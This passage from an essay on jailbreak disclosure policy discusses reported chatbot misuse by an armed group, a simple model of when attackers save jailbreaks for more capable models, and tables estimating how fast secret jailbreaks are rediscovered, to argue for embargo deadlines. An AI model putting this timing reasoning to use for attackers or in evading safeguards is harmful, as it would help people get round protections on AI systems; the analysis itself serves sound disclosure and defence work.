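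Former members said that foreign operatives had trained them, using laptops with encryption software (Chow, 2026, *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*). According to The Decoder, both factions also set up AI units and demonstrated the tools to members on a projector. The trainers might have taken their methods from a paper, a forum or their own experiments. A paper would be to blame only if the trainers used it and could not have managed without it.

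The study bears on Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions. It shows an armed group that shares knowledge internally and teaches it to people who could not have worked it out alone, so a single trainer who reads research can bring many others into the Goldilocks zone. It also shows that following a chatbot's advice does not guarantee success. One faction used AI to copy a motorcycle jump from a film, and 18 fighters died in training while eight made the jump. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that Juelich acknowledges the limits of her research and that the help may so far be confined to planning and troubleshooting. Former members' memories are also hard to check against chat records, which the AI companies hold.

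Some misuse may stay hidden because attackers are waiting. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* argues that an attacker with a strong jailbreak may save it for a more capable model, because using it now could lead to its discovery. In the essay's simple model, the chance that a jailbreak still works halves every *h* months, and the benefit of using it grows by the same amount each time AI capability doubles, which takes *τ* months. The best waiting time is *h*/ln 2 − *τ* months, or zero if that is negative.

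The essay sets *τ* at about 4.3 months, based on METR's measurements of AI progress. A jailbreak with a half-life of a year would then be worth saving for about 13 months, while one with a half-life under three months would be worth using at once. These half-lives are assumptions, and few criminals plan so carefully. The model still suggests that disclosure has a benefit that would not show up in misuse reports. When a researcher reports a jailbreak and the developer fixes it, the jailbreak also becomes useless to any attacker who had been saving it.

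### How quickly a secret loses its value

Keeping a jailbreak secret works only until someone else finds it. If other people independently find the same jailbreak at a constant average rate of *r* per week, the chance that at least one of them has it after *T* weeks is 1 − e^(−*rT*). The rates below are invented for illustration.

| Rate *r* per week | After 6 weeks | After 13 weeks | After a year |
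|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6% | 12% | 41% |
| 0.05 | 26% | 48% | 93% |
| 0.20 | 70% | 93% | Over 99% |

AISI gave at least six weeks' notice before announcing its attack on classifiers, and Google's researchers gave OpenAI 90 days, or about 13 weeks. At the middle rate, a developer that takes six weeks to repair its model has a 26% risk that somebody else finds the jailbreak first. If the repair takes only three weeks, slightly longer than Anthropic took after Amazon's report, the risk is 14%. Once the fix is in place, publication does much less harm, though variants of the jailbreak may still work.

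Until a fix arrives, the risk that the attack is no longer secret keeps rising, and at 13 weeks it is about 50%. Secrecy therefore offers less protection every week, while customers and other developers who were never told still can't prepare, which harms them as much as before. This is the best argument for a deadline, and it applies even when the developer is trying hard to fix the problem.

The calculation overstates the danger of waiting in one respect, because many people who rediscover a jailbreak would not misuse it. If only one in five would, the rate of harmful rediscovery falls from 0.05 to 0.01, and the risk at 13 weeks drops from 48% to 12%. A jailbreak held by one criminal group is also less dangerous than one posted publicly for every group to use, unless the group that has it shares it widely.

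It also understates attackers' chances because they can use any jailbreak that works, not just the same one. In his talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long his team needs to break them, which he calls a pretty rough metric. A team that can find a new jailbreak in hours is hindered little when someone else keeps theirs secret.

In *Taking Stock*, a study of ordinary software, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that other people had independently rediscovered 12.7% of the flaws in their data, above earlier estimates of 1% to 9%. The figure was 10.8% for Google's Chrome browser and 21.9% for its Android phone software. For those two products, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure, which suggests the rate isn't constant. People may look in the same places at the same time, for instance after a new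 feature or research tool appears.

Converting these figures into weekly rates gives only a rough comparison. If 12.7% of flaws were rediscovered evenly over a year, *r* would be about 0.003. If 60% of those rediscoveries fell in the first month, *r* would be about 0.02 for that month. The essay on saving jailbreaks cites an estimate that a secret software exploit survives for a median of about five years before someone discovers and discloses it, which also gives an *r* of about 0.003. The middle rate in the table is higher than all of these.

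No comparable figure for jailbreaks seems to be public. The rate could be higher, because anyone with a chatbot account can search for jailbreaks and many people try similar tricks. While Google's researchers were studying how ChatGPT recited its training data in 2023, other users came across the same odd behaviour within about a month. The rate might be much lower for a complicated automated attack. AISI's check on whether engineers could rebuild its attack from the paper doesn't measure this rate, because those engineers started with a description that an independent finder would lack.

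Bounty programmes could use reports they already hold to estimate how often different people find the same jailbreak. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023) did this for flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, using the probability that several people find the same flaw as a measure of how hard it is to find. 0DIN lists prices for second and third finders, so it presumably records duplicates, and Anthropic and OpenAI could count theirs too. The programmes could publish the share of jailbreaks that more than one person reported, and the typical gap between reports, without revealing how the jailbreaks work. These figures would give jailbreak embargoes a factual basis, which they now lack.

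Open-weight models are different because no fix will reach the copies people have already downloaded. At a weekly rediscovery rate of 0.01, there is a 59% chance that nobody else will have found the jailbreak after a year, so withholding it could protect people for a long time. At 0.20, someone else would probably find it within a month, and an early warning would at least let companies that use the model add their own filters. In either case, a skilled attacker may not need the jailbreak, since they can retrain the model until it stops refusing. Long secrecy therefore makes most sense for a jailbreak that is hard to find but easy to use, on an open-weight model capable of serious harm.
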